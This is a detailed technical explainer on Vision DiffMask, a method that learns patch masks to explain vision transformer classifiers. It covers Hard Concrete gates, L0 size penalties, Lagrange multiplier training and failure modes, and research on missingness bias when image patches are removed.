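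### The picture on the screen is not the model's input

In the released code, the replacement vector b has the length of a token and replaces the patch's embedding. Mask values between 0 and 1 during training therefore mix the embedding with b rather than blending pixels. The paper is less clear. It describes enlarging the mask to pixels before the replacement and explains that multiplying the input by the mask would turn removed patches black, which suggests that b replaces pixels.

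The replacement happens before the model adds the position vectors, so the network still receives a token marked with the removed patch's position, such as row 3, column 5. It no longer receives the patch's content.

The demonstration program that accompanies the method smooths the mask and draws it over the photograph for display. The masked class probabilities beside the picture come from a separate run, in which b replaced the embeddings. Passing the displayed picture to the classifier would be a different test, with faded pixels in place of b, and could give different probabilities. The check described earlier, running the model again on the masked input, requires the learned b and access to the model's embeddings.

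### How much hindsight remains

On the digit task, DiffMask avoids hindsight bias because its gates do not have the answer. Gates that did could remove all the 1s whenever the answer is yes, since the 8s would still outnumber them, and all the 8s whenever the answer is no. This rule never changes an answer, so training on a large dataset would not discourage it, and the reward for small masks would favour it. The explanation would then leave out one of the two digits the network had counted.

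The late gates in Vision DiffMask have this kind of access. After 10 or 11 layers, the network has done most of its computation, and the patch tokens, too, contain features that distinguish the classes. The gate on layer 12 computes its votes from the patch tokens that leave that layer, which have no effect on the prediction because the classification head uses only the class token. These patch tokens can still contain a lot of information about the prediction.

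The classifier described earlier can recognise a horse picture from either the horse or the source tag. If a token indicates "horse" and its patch contains part of a tag, a late gate could learn to keep the tag and remove the animal. That rule would hold for every tagged photograph in the dataset. Amortisation makes it hard for a mask to exploit an accident of one photograph, but it offers much less protection against shortcuts that recur throughout the data, which matter most to someone checking a classifier. The gate's access to class information also creates a separate risk, that the choice of patches itself passes the class on to the model.

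This does not prove that trained gates perform so badly. But a gate still handles one patch at a time, which makes it difficult to coordinate a minimal set, and the masks that Nalmpantis and colleagues show for single-object photographs usually cover most of the object. They do not report a comparison of masks from the early gates alone with masks from all 14, which would show how much the late gates contribute.

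GraphMask ties each decision more closely to the layer it affects. The gate for an edge at layer k receives the states of the two connected nodes at that layer and decides whether to keep the message sent along the edge at the same layer. Vision DiffMask instead uses activations from the end of the network to decide which patches to keep at the input. Restricting it to early gates would bring it closer to GraphMask, but with less information, the gates would have to keep more patches to avoid removing ones the model needs.

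### Which layer removed the patch

Multiplying the keep probabilities from all the gates also discards the record of which gate removed each patch, and that record made DiffMask informative for text. In an invented example, three patches end with the same mask value of 0.05, but gate 2 removes patch A, gate 13 removes patch B, and every gate gives patch C a keep probability of about 0.81.

| Product so far | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
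|---|---|---|---|
| After gate 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| After gate 7 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| After gate 13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| After gate 14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Patch A could be marked for removal from its pixels and location alone. Patch B was marked for removal only by gates near the end of the network. No single gate gave a strong signal to remove patch C. The final map shows all three in the same shade, although there is by far the most reason to suspect hindsight in the removal of patch B, because the network had nearly finished its computation by then.

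The information can be recovered, because the released code calculates the running product after every gate and can stop at any chosen one. A user could therefore draw the kind of layer-by-layer chart that De Cao and colleagues made for BERT. But a late removal would be hard to interpret if training had rewarded only the full product. Removing a patch at an early gate earns no extra reward if a later gate removes it anyway, so a patch kept at the early gate would not mean that the early layer lacked the information to remove it. To make the gates' outputs comparable, training has to stop the product at different layers from one step to the next, so that the gates up to each layer learn to produce a good mask without the later ones.

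## How the mask is trained to be small without changing the prediction

During training, the gates need a single quantity to reduce, one that rewards removing patches and penalises changing the prediction. Nalmpantis and colleagues start from a constrained problem:

minimise Σ L0(z) over the training images, subject to D_KL[y ‖ ŷ] ≤ m

L0(z) is the number of patches with a nonzero mask value. The tolerance m, which starts at 0.1, limits how far the masked prediction ŷ can move from the original prediction y.

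A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly loose. With only two classes, it lets a probability of 0.90 fall to about 0.72, and it can even let the top class change. In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, the original probabilities were 0.50 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat" and 0.20 for anything else. A mask that gave 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20 would have a KL divergence of only 0.036, so it would pass even though the classifier now ranks "cat" first. Training also rewards every further removal, so a mask from a successful run should change the prediction by roughly as much as m allows.

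### Why a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow

Most of the single-image methods penalise the sum or mean of the mask values, so a half-faded patch adds less to the penalty than a fully visible one. The L0 penalty is the same for a value of 0.3 as for a value of 1, so fading a patch doesn't reduce the penalty until the value reaches exactly zero. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out this advantage of L0 for a different problem, removing weights from a network.

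The same property makes the count hard to minimise with gradient descent. The count jumps when a mask value reaches zero but doesn't change as the value approaches zero. If a value falls from 0.30 to 0.29, for example, the count stays the same, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction for updating the mask.

Yes/no gates have a similar problem. Suppose a gate has a 0.60 probability of keeping a patch. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the patch if the number is below 0.60. If the draw is 0.35, the patch stays. It would also stay if the probability were 0.61, so the classifier would receive the same masked image. For almost any draw, a small change in the probability doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the KL divergence is also zero.

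An older method, REINFORCE, draws whole masks at random, measures the loss for each, and makes the decisions in the masks with lower loss more probable. Its updates go in the right direction on average, but they are very noisy because a single loss is used to judge 196 separate decisions. Louizos and colleagues note that reducing the noise takes extra models or several runs of the network.

The DiffMask paper also rejects two simpler ways to train a mask of yes/no decisions. The straight-through estimator makes hard decisions when it runs the network but treats them as smooth when it computes gradients, which biases the gradients. The other method replaces each decision with a random value strictly between 0 and 1, drawn from the binary concrete distribution. These values have proper gradients but never reach zero, so every patch would leave a trace in the input.

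### The Hard Concrete distribution

The solution that Louizos and colleagues introduced, and that DiffMask adopted, is the Hard Concrete distribution. It produces votes that vary smoothly with the gate's output and can still be exactly zero. Write g for a gate's output on one patch (the u in the earlier formula for the gates) and ε for the random noise. A vote v takes four steps:

1. Draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1.
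2. Compute s = sigmoid( (ln(ε / (1 − ε)) + g) / t ).
3. Stretch the result: s̄ = s · (r − l) + l.
4. Clip it to the range from 0 to 1: v = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

In step 2, the logarithm turns ε into a number that can be large in either direction and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Adding g shifts the odds. Dividing by t, a small number called the temperature, moves the total away from zero, so that s usually lands close to 0 or 1. Step 3 stretches the range of s to run from l to r, with l below zero, and step 4 turns everything below zero into an exact zero. (The DiffMask paper prints the stretch with l and r swapped, which would make a high gate output remove the patch.)

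With l = −0.2, r = 1, t = 0.2 and a neutral gate (g = 0), a draw of ε = 0.6 gives s = 0.884 and s̄ = 0.860, so the vote is 0.86. A draw of ε = 0.3 gives s = 0.014 and s̄ = −0.183, so the vote is 0. If g rises to 0.1 with the same draws, the first vote rises to 0.91 and the second stays at 0. The first draw therefore gives the optimiser a gradient and the second doesn't, but many draws together provide enough gradients to train the gate. Because ε doesn't depend on g, the program can treat each draw as a fixed number and calculate how the vote changes with g.

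At these settings, an undecided gate's value is exactly 0 in 42% of draws and above 0.9 in another 38%. Most values are therefore close to 0 or 1, but enough fall in between to supply gradients. Louizos and colleagues used l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and a temperature of 2/3, at which about two thirds of an undecided gate's values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their gates can also equal exactly 1, whereas with r = 1 the value can only approach 1, which matches the range that Nalmpantis and colleagues give for their gates.

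### Replacing the count with its expected value

The Hard Concrete distribution gives the KL divergence a usable gradient, but the gradient of the count of non-zero values is still zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses the expected count, which depends on the probability that each vote is non-zero, and that probability has an exact formula.

A vote is non-zero when s̄ > 0, which means that s > −l / (r − l). Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

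(ln(ε / (1 − ε)) + g) / t > ln(−l / r)

and rearranging gives

ln(ε / (1 − ε)) > t · ln(−l / r) − g

For uniform ε, the left side exceeds any number a with probability sigmoid(−a). So

P(v ≠ 0) = sigmoid( g − t · ln(−l / r) )

With the settings above, t · ln(−l / r) is 0.2 × ln(0.2), or −0.322, so the probability is sigmoid(g + 0.322). The formula contains no noise and changes smoothly with g.

Vision DiffMask multiplies the votes of 14 gates, so a patch's mask value is non-zero only if all 14 votes are. Since each gate's noise is independent, the probability of a non-zero mask value is the product of the 14 probabilities of a non-zero vote. The table shows the case where all 14 gates have the same output.

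| Gate output g | Probability that one vote is non-zero | Mean of one vote | Probability that all 14 votes are non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

An undecided gate is slightly more likely than not to let a patch through, but a patch stays only if all 14 gates let it through. With 14 undecided gates, that happens about once in 2,000 draws. If all the gates started out undecided, about 91% of the sampled masks would remove all 196 patches. Training therefore has to start with gates that are nearly certain to let most patches through. For a patch to have a 70% chance of staying, each gate must let it through with a probability of about 0.975.

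### The score on the map is a mean

The size penalty depends on the probability of a non-zero vote, but Vision DiffMask's map shows a different number. According to Nalmpantis and colleagues, each trained gate outputs the expected value of its vote instead of a random draw, and the final score is the product of these means. The mean is lower than the probability because a vote of 0.3 counts fully as non-zero but adds only 0.3 to the mean. An undecided gate has a mean of 0.47 and a probability of 0.58. For 14 gates at g = 5, the probability that all the votes are non-zero is 0.93, and the product of the means is about 0.90.

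Other methods with such gates summarise them differently. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and compute sigmoid(g) · (r − l) + l, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At the settings above, this gives 0.40 for an undecided gate and exactly 0 for g = −3. For text, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, use 0 or 1 if either is the most likely outcome, and the mean if a value in between is most likely. The same trained gates can therefore produce a map with faint grey areas or one with exact zeros, depending on the summary.

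The choice also affects which inputs the tolerance covers. During training, the KL limit applies to the classifier's predictions under masks made of random votes. A score of 0.5 usually means that the patch was almost fully visible in some draws and absent in the others. Blending the patch half and half with the replacement vector makes a different input, one the classifier rarely received in training. The difference is small where the scores are close to 0 or 1, as most are in Vision DiffMask, but the prediction needs to be checked separately for a map with many intermediate scores.

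### How much better than trial and error

De Cao and colleagues found that, on text, Hard Concrete gates reached the optimal mask for 33% of the sentences and REINFORCE for 9%. Since even the better method usually missed the optimum, a mask trained to keep the smallest set of patches may well be larger than necessary.

Bastings and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. They trained a selector to pick words from a beer review, and a second network predicted a rating from those words. The selector used either yes/no votes trained with REINFORCE or votes from a distribution closely related to the Hard Concrete. Both versions selected the same share of the text, and the table gives the percentage of selected words that people had also marked as relevant.

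| Aspect of the beer | Share of words selected | REINFORCE | Continuous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

These percentages measure agreement with people, so they concern plausibility more than faithfulness. Trial and error can work for images too. *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026) trains a vision transformer to process only a fraction of the patches, and on two datasets the transformer reached 98.8% and 99.8% of the accuracy of the larger model it learned from. However, that system is meant to save computation and does not explain an existing classifier.

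### A price for changing the prediction

Gradient descent can't handle a strict limit such as KL ≤ m directly, so Nalmpantis and colleagues turn the limit into a price. The loss becomes

L0(z) + λ · (D_KL[y ‖ ŷ] − m)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily KL divergence counts against the number of patches kept. It starts at 20. Removing a patch then lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by 20 times the increase in KL divergence, so the patch should be kept if removing it would increase the divergence by more than 1/20, or 0.05. If removing a patch of grass adds 0.001, a patch of the bridle 0.03 and the horse's eye 0.20, the mask removes the grass and the bridle and keeps the eye. At a λ of 50, the threshold falls to 0.02, and the mask keeps the bridle too.

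These thresholds hold when L0 is a count, as Nalmpantis and colleagues define it. If a program divides the count by the 196 patches, removing one patch lowers L0 by only 1/196, and the threshold at λ = 20 drops to about 0.00026. All three patches would then stay. Such averaging is common, so a value of λ means little without the scale of L0. *Position* (2025), for example, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, replaces the count of active gates with the fraction of weights that are active.

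The effect of removing a patch on the prediction also depends on what else the mask has removed. In the photograph with the source tag, removing the tag barely changes the prediction while the horse is visible, but changes it a lot once the horse is gone.

A fixed λ would be simpler, but the right value is hard to guess. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained image classifiers with Hard Concrete gates on parts of the network and a fixed penalty on the number of active gates. More than 80% of the gates stayed active as they raised the penalty by several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%. When they set a target for the share and let the multiplier adjust, the networks consistently reached the target.

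Vision DiffMask adjusts λ similarly. λ rises when the KL divergence is above the tolerance m, which favors keeping patches, and falls when the divergence is below m, which favors removing them. Training updates the gates and the replacement vector to lower the loss and updates λ to raise it, and should settle where the KL divergence is close to m.

Training uses one λ for the whole dataset, so it enforces the tolerance only on average. In a batch of 16 images, 15 could have a KL divergence of 0.02 and the last one 1.3. The average is 0.1, so λ does not change, even though the mask for the last image has badly altered the prediction. Someone who relies on a particular mask should therefore compute the KL divergence for that image.

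Fixing the tolerance lets the mask's size vary from image to image. Bastings and colleagues instead fix the share of text to select and look for the best predictions at that size. Extremal perturbations also fix the size first. Masks of equal size are easier to compare, but when the evidence covers most of a photograph, a small fixed area would force the method to discard patches the model needs.

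### One training step

In outline, the program repeats the following for each batch.

```
y, h = classifier(x)                  # full images; store activations

for each image, patch i and gate k:
    g = gate[k](h, i)
    e = random number between 0 and 1
    s = sigmoid((log(e / (1 - e)) + g) / t)
    v[k, i] = clip(s * (r - l) + l, 0, 1)
    p[k, i] = sigmoid(g - t * log(-l / r))

z[i] = product of v[k, i] over the gates
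size = sum over i of (product of p[k, i] over the gates)

y_masked = classifier(z * x + (1 - z) * b)
excess = KL(y, y_masked) - m

loss = batch average of (size + lambda * excess)
change the gates and b to lower the loss
lambda = max(0, lambda + rate * batch average of excess)
```

Here x stands for the patch embeddings and b for the learned replacement vector. The random votes v form the mask, and the probabilities p measure its size. Updating the gates requires backpropagating through the frozen classifier, so each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

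The last line is the simplest way to update λ, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues use the same rule. It reacts unevenly here. At a rate of 0.3, a KL divergence of 2 raises λ by 0.57 in one step. A KL divergence of 0 lowers it by only 0.03, since the excess can never be less than −0.1. A few bad batches can therefore keep the price high for a long time. (Nalmpantis and colleagues use a variant of Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, which should reduce the difference.)

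Gallego-Posada and colleagues had the same problem of constraint violations building up in the multiplier, and solved it by resetting the multiplier to zero whenever the constraint is met. This would be risky for Vision DiffMask. With the multiplier at zero, their network is still trained to be accurate, but Vision DiffMask would be trained only to shrink the mask, so its gates would start removing everything.

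*DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination to shrink large language models built from many interchangeable sub-networks, called experts. It freezes the original weights, uses Hard Concrete gates to choose which experts to keep, and penalises the KL divergence from the original model's output. A multiplier holds the expected number of experts near a target. Meeting a target on average doesn't guarantee a clear choice, so a second stage keeps exactly the required number of experts and continues training with straight-through gradients. Vision DiffMask has no such stage and relies on the gates to settle at or near 0 or 1 without it.

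### Settings and cost

Nalmpantis and colleagues trained the gates on CIFAR-10 first and used the result as the starting point for ImageNet. In the table, α is the stretch factor from the earlier gate formula.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random gates | Gates trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Passes through the training images | 25 | 1 |
| Training time | 10 hours | 18 hours |
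| Stretch factor α | 15 | 20 |
| Learning rate, gates | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, replacement vector | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Learning rate, λ | 0.3 | 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10 each batch contained 16 images. The learning rate for λ is 15,000 times the rate for the gates, because λ is a single number that may have to move by tens of units, while the gates contain many weights that each need only small changes. *BFHD* (2026), a method for clinical measurements that also uses Hard Concrete gates, reports that separate rates for the gates and the main network were critical, because a single rate made the gates unstable or harmed the network.

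The hours in the table cover one successful run. They exclude any failed runs and the search for α and β, which Nalmpantis and colleagues call extensive.

### How training fails

Even with the best settings, only some random seeds led to a usable model. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to the first few passes through the data. If the initial mask changes the predictions a lot, training has to reach a better one quickly, before λ moves too far in one direction. They don't report what share of runs failed or compare the masks from different successful runs. Anyone training the method on a new classifier should expect to try several seeds, and should check whether the resulting masks agree.

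The values of α and β largely determine whether a run can succeed. Without the stretch, g stays between −1 and 1, so by the formula for P(v ≠ 0), the probability of a non-zero vote can't exceed 0.79 at the settings used above. Over 14 gates, that gives a patch at most a 4% chance of staying, whatever the gates learn. Nalmpantis and colleagues found that training without the stretch tended to end with the whole image masked.

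Too large a β causes the opposite failure, where the gates cannot learn to remove patches. With α = 15 and β = 20, for instance, g could never fall below 5, so every patch would have at least a 93% chance of staying. The chosen values, α = 15 and β = 8, allow the gates to learn both to keep and to remove patches.

When training begins, the gates mask about 30% of the image on CIFAR-10. If every small network started with an output of 0, g would be 8 everywhere and the gates would remove only about 0.3% of the patches. The rest of the 30% must come from patches to which at least one untrained gate happens to give a strongly negative output. The random seed therefore determines which patches are missing at the start, which helps explain why the outcome depends on the seed.

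A run that begins by masking too much has trouble recovering, because the gates' votes are multiplied together. The KL divergence can push a gate to restore a patch only if the other 13 gates let the patch through in that draw. If those 13 gates favor neither keeping nor masking the patch, this happens less than once in 1,000 draws. The classifier then receives almost nothing but replacement vectors, so its masked prediction barely depends on the image.

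Nalmpantis and colleagues add that λ then slowly falls to zero, so that only the mask's size is left to minimise. This contradicts their formula, in which λ rises when the KL divergence is above the tolerance. A falling λ would fit an optimiser that adjusts λ to lower the loss instead of raising it. Their explanation of the opposite failure, in which nothing is masked, has the same problem. They write that the optimiser increases α to keep the KL divergence near zero, until it outweighs the reward for small masks. They probably mean λ, since α is a fixed setting, but λ should fall when the KL divergence is below the tolerance. Their observations of both failures may still be right even if these explanations are wrong.

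They suggest looking for a way to set the initial mask directly. Existing methods with such gates vary widely in how many they close at the start. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) closes only 1%, and *BFHD* closes 65%. Both train the main network along with the gates, so the network can adapt to what is missing. A frozen classifier cannot adapt, and the replacement vector is the only part of the masked input that can adjust to the classifier. Nalmpantis and colleagues found that this vector also failed to learn when the initial masks removed too much.

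## What stands in for a removed patch

The classifier that Vision DiffMask explains was trained on whole photographs, without the replacement vector b or black squares. Its prediction on a masked image may therefore change because masking removed evidence it needed, or because the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike those it was trained on. Only the first cause shows which patches matter. An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, because the replacement may have supplied the same evidence as the removed patches.

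*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) defines missingness bias as a systematic shift in predictions caused by how parts of an image are removed, regardless of what those parts contained. In one example, the convolutional network ResNet-50 recognised a flatworm in the full photograph. With black squares over some patches, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. With the tokens for the same patches deleted, a small vision transformer, ViT-S, predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

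### Fills, vectors and gaps

A convolutional network slides small filters over a continuous grid of pixels, so a removed patch has to be replaced with something. Black is the usual choice because values near zero are thought to be neutral. Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for this. A network also adds constants to its sums, so a zero input doesn't produce a zero response, and a black square next to a visible patch creates an edge that wasn't in the photograph.

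Other colours don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, and the results for ResNet-50 closely matched those for black. Blurring the removed region reduced the bias without eliminating it. But blurring leaves some information in the image, and they could still roughly tell what was in completely blurred photographs. A mask fitted with a blur may therefore discard a region because the classifier can still recognise its contents when blurred.

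A generative model can fill the removed patches with realistic content. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) samples several fills that fit the visible part of the image and averages the classifier's predictions over them. If the mask hides a horse's body and leaves some grass, some fills should contain a horse and others only more grass, and the average reflects that uncertainty. The paper reports that sampling several fills leads to more plausible selections than using a constant fill. For every mask, each sample requires one run of the generator and one of the classifier. The result also depends on the generator. If it always restores the body when the head is visible, the body will seem dispensable even if the classifier relied on it.

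Transformers offer another option because, after the first step, they process a list of tokens that can have any length. Token dropping deletes the removed patches' tokens, while the remaining tokens keep their position vectors. Attention masking leaves every token in the list but stops the other tokens from attending to those of the removed patches.

| Stand-in | What the classifier receives | Accepts mask values between 0 and 1 | Main weakness |
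|---|---|---|---|
| Black, mean or random colour | A flat or noisy square | Yes | Its colour and edges can suggest a class |
| Blur | A coarse version of the patch | Yes | Information leaks through |
| Generated fill | Realistic content, averaged over samples | Only by blending, which makes it less realistic | Slow, and depends on the generator |
| Learned vector b | The same vector at every removed position | Yes | Training tunes it to preserve predictions |
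| Token dropping | A shorter list of tokens | No | The classifier may never have trained on short lists |
| Attention masking | A full list, with some tokens ignored | Yes, with a small change | Same as token dropping |

### From flatworms to crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues measured the bias by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, a few at a time. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, which is similar in size, and trained both with the same basic image augmentations. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They removed patches at random, most salient first or least salient first, and used the same ResNet-50 saliency map to rank the patches for both models.

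With half the patches removed, ResNet-50 mostly predicted a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first, but most of ViT-S's stayed the same after large parts of the image were removed. WordNet, a database of word meanings, was used to measure how closely the new predictions were related to the original ones. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the originals, while ViT-S's were usually for a related class.

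The black squares must have caused the drift towards "maze", because losing part of the dog reduces the evidence for "dog" without adding any for a maze.

The effect also appeared in three other kinds of convolutional network, in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, and when the removed regions were irregular and followed the contours of the image. It was weaker for very large squares. When Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes, ViT-S still found the same other objects more consistently than ResNet-50 did. ViT-S also kept its predictions on CIFAR-10 after large parts of the enlarged images were removed.

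### Explanations that change with the fill colour

Missingness bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the two lists of top-ranked patches as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. On ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction with different fill colours overlapped barely more than random explanations did.

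For ViT-S with dropped tokens, agreement was perfect, but only because there is no fill colour to vary. Dropping tokens removes one arbitrary choice from the explanation but doesn't show that the explanation is right.

They then used the top-k test to check whether the explanations reflected the model. The test removes the k patches with the highest scores and records how often the prediction changes, so a better explanation should change the prediction after fewer removals. They tested four explanations on each model: its own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one.

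| Explanation tested | Effect on ResNet-50 (black patches) | Effect on ViT-S (dropped tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Predictions change quickly | Predictions change most quickly |
| From a copy with a different random start | About the same | Second most quickly |
| From the other architecture | About the same | Few predictions change |
| Random | About the same | Few predictions change |

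On ResNet-50, real explanations were indistinguishable from random ones in the test. This included a mask that Jain and colleagues optimised by gradient descent, with one value per patch and a black fill, following Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game. The masks may still have been informative, because the test itself paints patches black, and the black squares changed predictions so readily that it hardly mattered which patches they covered.

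Jain and colleagues next trained new copies of both models on images with half the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet-50 was much more stable, and its own explanation now did best in the top-k test. Retraining barely changed ViT-S in either respect. They conclude that researchers can drop tokens from the original vision transformer without retraining it.

### Architecture or removal method

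The main comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S varies both the architecture and the removal method, painting patches black for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. An appendix separates the two effects by painting patches black for ViT-S too. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures: the spread of predictions over classes, the share of answers that changed, and how closely the new answers were related to the original ones. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

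A good part of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself. One likely reason is that a black square aligned with the patch grid is encoded as a single token, so no token starts with a mix of black and visible pixels. In a convolutional network, filters straddle the edge of the square from the first layer.

This is fairly good news for Vision DiffMask, which replaces whole patch embeddings in a transformer. The worst results in the literature, in which explanations are no better than random, come from covering parts of the image with black squares in convolutional networks, and there is no reason to expect failures of that size here. But b still adds content that was not in the image, and dropping the tokens would avoid this.

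### How a soft mask can enter attention

A token can only be dropped or kept. Jain and colleagues say this is why they couldn't use dropping for masks optimised by gradient descent, which need values between 0 and 1. Attention masking can avoid this limitation.

With s_ij for the score that compares token i's query with token j's key, the attention weights are

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

To remove patch j, Covert and colleagues subtract a very large number from the attention score s_ij before the softmax, for every token i in every layer. This makes the attention weights on patch j zero, so no token receives information from it, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the classifier uses only the class token for its prediction, the output is the same as if patch j's token had been dropped.

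Covert and colleagues use masks of zeros and ones, but the formula extends to values in between. Adding ln z_j to the score, where z_j is the mask value, multiplies the exponential by z_j:

a_ij = z_j · exp(s_ij) / Σ_k z_k · exp(s_ik)

A mask value of 1 leaves the patch alone, 0 removes it, and 0.5 makes it count as half a copy of itself. Suppose three tokens A, B and C have exponential scores of 4, 2 and 2, and the mask applies to A.

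| Mask value of A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the weights by the mask after the softmax would be simpler, but with A removed, B and C would keep weights of 0.25 each. The weights would add up to 0.5, so the output would shrink to half its normal scale. Covert and colleagues also tested masking after the softmax.

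The soft formula has a usable gradient even at z = 0. In the example, the slope of A's weight there is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1, so the optimiser still receives information about the effect of restoring the patch. A program should multiply the exponentials by z directly, since the logarithm of zero is infinite and would make the gradient unusable.

The size penalty has to be chosen carefully, though, because attention depends on the ratios between the tokens' shares. Suppose all 196 patches have a mask value of 0.1, the class token stays at 1, and all the scores are equal. The patches still receive 19.6 / 20.6, or 95%, of the attention, compared with 99.5% without a mask. A penalty on the sum of the mask values would fall by 90%, even though the classifier would lose very little. The L0 count used in Vision DiffMask doesn't fall in this case, because it counts a patch at 0.1 the same as a patch at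 1.

With attention masking, the gates would need no replacement vector. They would take soft values during training and end near 0 or 1, where masking patches gives the same result as dropping them. The classifier would still have to work with far fewer patches than it was trained on.

### Transformers that need practice with gaps

Kang and colleagues say that an image with dropped tokens stays within the model's natural input space. That is reasonable for their method, which drops one of 196 tokens. They also show eight masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, including a panda it labeled a soccer ball, and that vision transformers classified correctly when the masked tokens were dropped. But these are selected examples, and a sparse explanation may keep only 20 or 30 of the 196 patches.

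Covert and colleagues deleted patches at random from the inputs of ViT-Base classifiers for ten ImageNet classes, bone and joint X-rays, and pet breeds. They then calculated the KL divergence of the new prediction from the original. Without changing the classifiers, they tried masking attention before and after the softmax, setting the pixels or the token embeddings to zero, and inserting random patches from other images. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the unchanged classifiers' predictions drifted increasingly far from the originals, including under attention masking.

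The best results came from a surrogate model, which is a copy of the classifier fine-tuned to reproduce the original's predictions from partly masked images. With f for the original, g for the surrogate and x_s for the visible patches, the training minimises

average of D_KL[f(x) ‖ g(x_s)]

over images and random masks. To draw a mask, the program first picks a number of patches, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many patches at random. This gives the surrogate practice with nearly empty images as well as nearly complete ones. After fine-tuning, attention masking and zeroed pixels worked about equally well. Practice with gaps therefore mattered more than what filled them.

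The loss also makes the distinction between lost evidence and strange inputs precise. Many images could share the visible part x_s. Write f̄ for the average of the original classifier's predictions over all of them. Then, for a given x_s,

average D_KL[f(x) ‖ g(x_s)] = D_KL[f̄ ‖ g(x_s)] + average D_KL[f(x) ‖ f̄]

The last term is the lost evidence, which no model can recover from the visible patches. The term before it measures how badly the model handles the masked input and is zero for a perfect surrogate.

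Suppose, with invented numbers, that only some grass is visible. Half the images with that grass show a horse and half show a cow, and the classifier gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9 from the full image. The best prediction from the grass alone is 0.5 for each animal, so the lost evidence is 0.368. If the masked classifier instead gives 0.2 for "horse" and 0.8 for "cow", its total divergence is 0.591, and the extra 0.223 comes from its response to the masked input. For a given set of visible patches, the lost evidence is the same for every removal method, so differences between methods at the same number of random patches reflect only how well the model handles the gaps.

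These results seem to conflict with the conclusion of Jain and colleagues that vision transformers need no retraining. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, which can stay the same even when the probabilities shift a lot. That can't be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy. The models and datasets also differed, and Jain and colleagues always retrained with half the patches missing, whereas the surrogates were trained with every amount missing. The warning from Covert and colleagues is more relevant to Vision DiffMask, which keeps the whole set of class probabilities within a tolerance and often removes most of the image.

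Text models behave in much the same way. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the drop in accuracy, with ten random starts for each model. Attention masking and BERT's mask token caused the smallest drops. On film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Deleting words lowered one model's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking, probably because deletion moves the later words to new positions. Dropping tokens in a vision transformer does not change the positions of the remaining tokens.

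Realistic fills did worst. Averaging over words proposed by a language model regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method. A plausible word can be evidence for the wrong answer, so a realistic fill isn't necessarily neutral. When Hase and colleagues also trained the models on masked inputs, accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between the methods almost disappeared.

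### Medical images and a correction at the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a bias in vision transformers that attention masking did not eliminate. They trained ViT-B/16 on medical images and removed up to 15 of every 16 patches. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant areas changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still fully visible.

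Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images, using the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If a model splits its predictions evenly between two classes on complete images and 80 to 20 on masked ones, the bias is 0.193. The table gives the bias for two datasets. The brain scan figures come from the anonymous review draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

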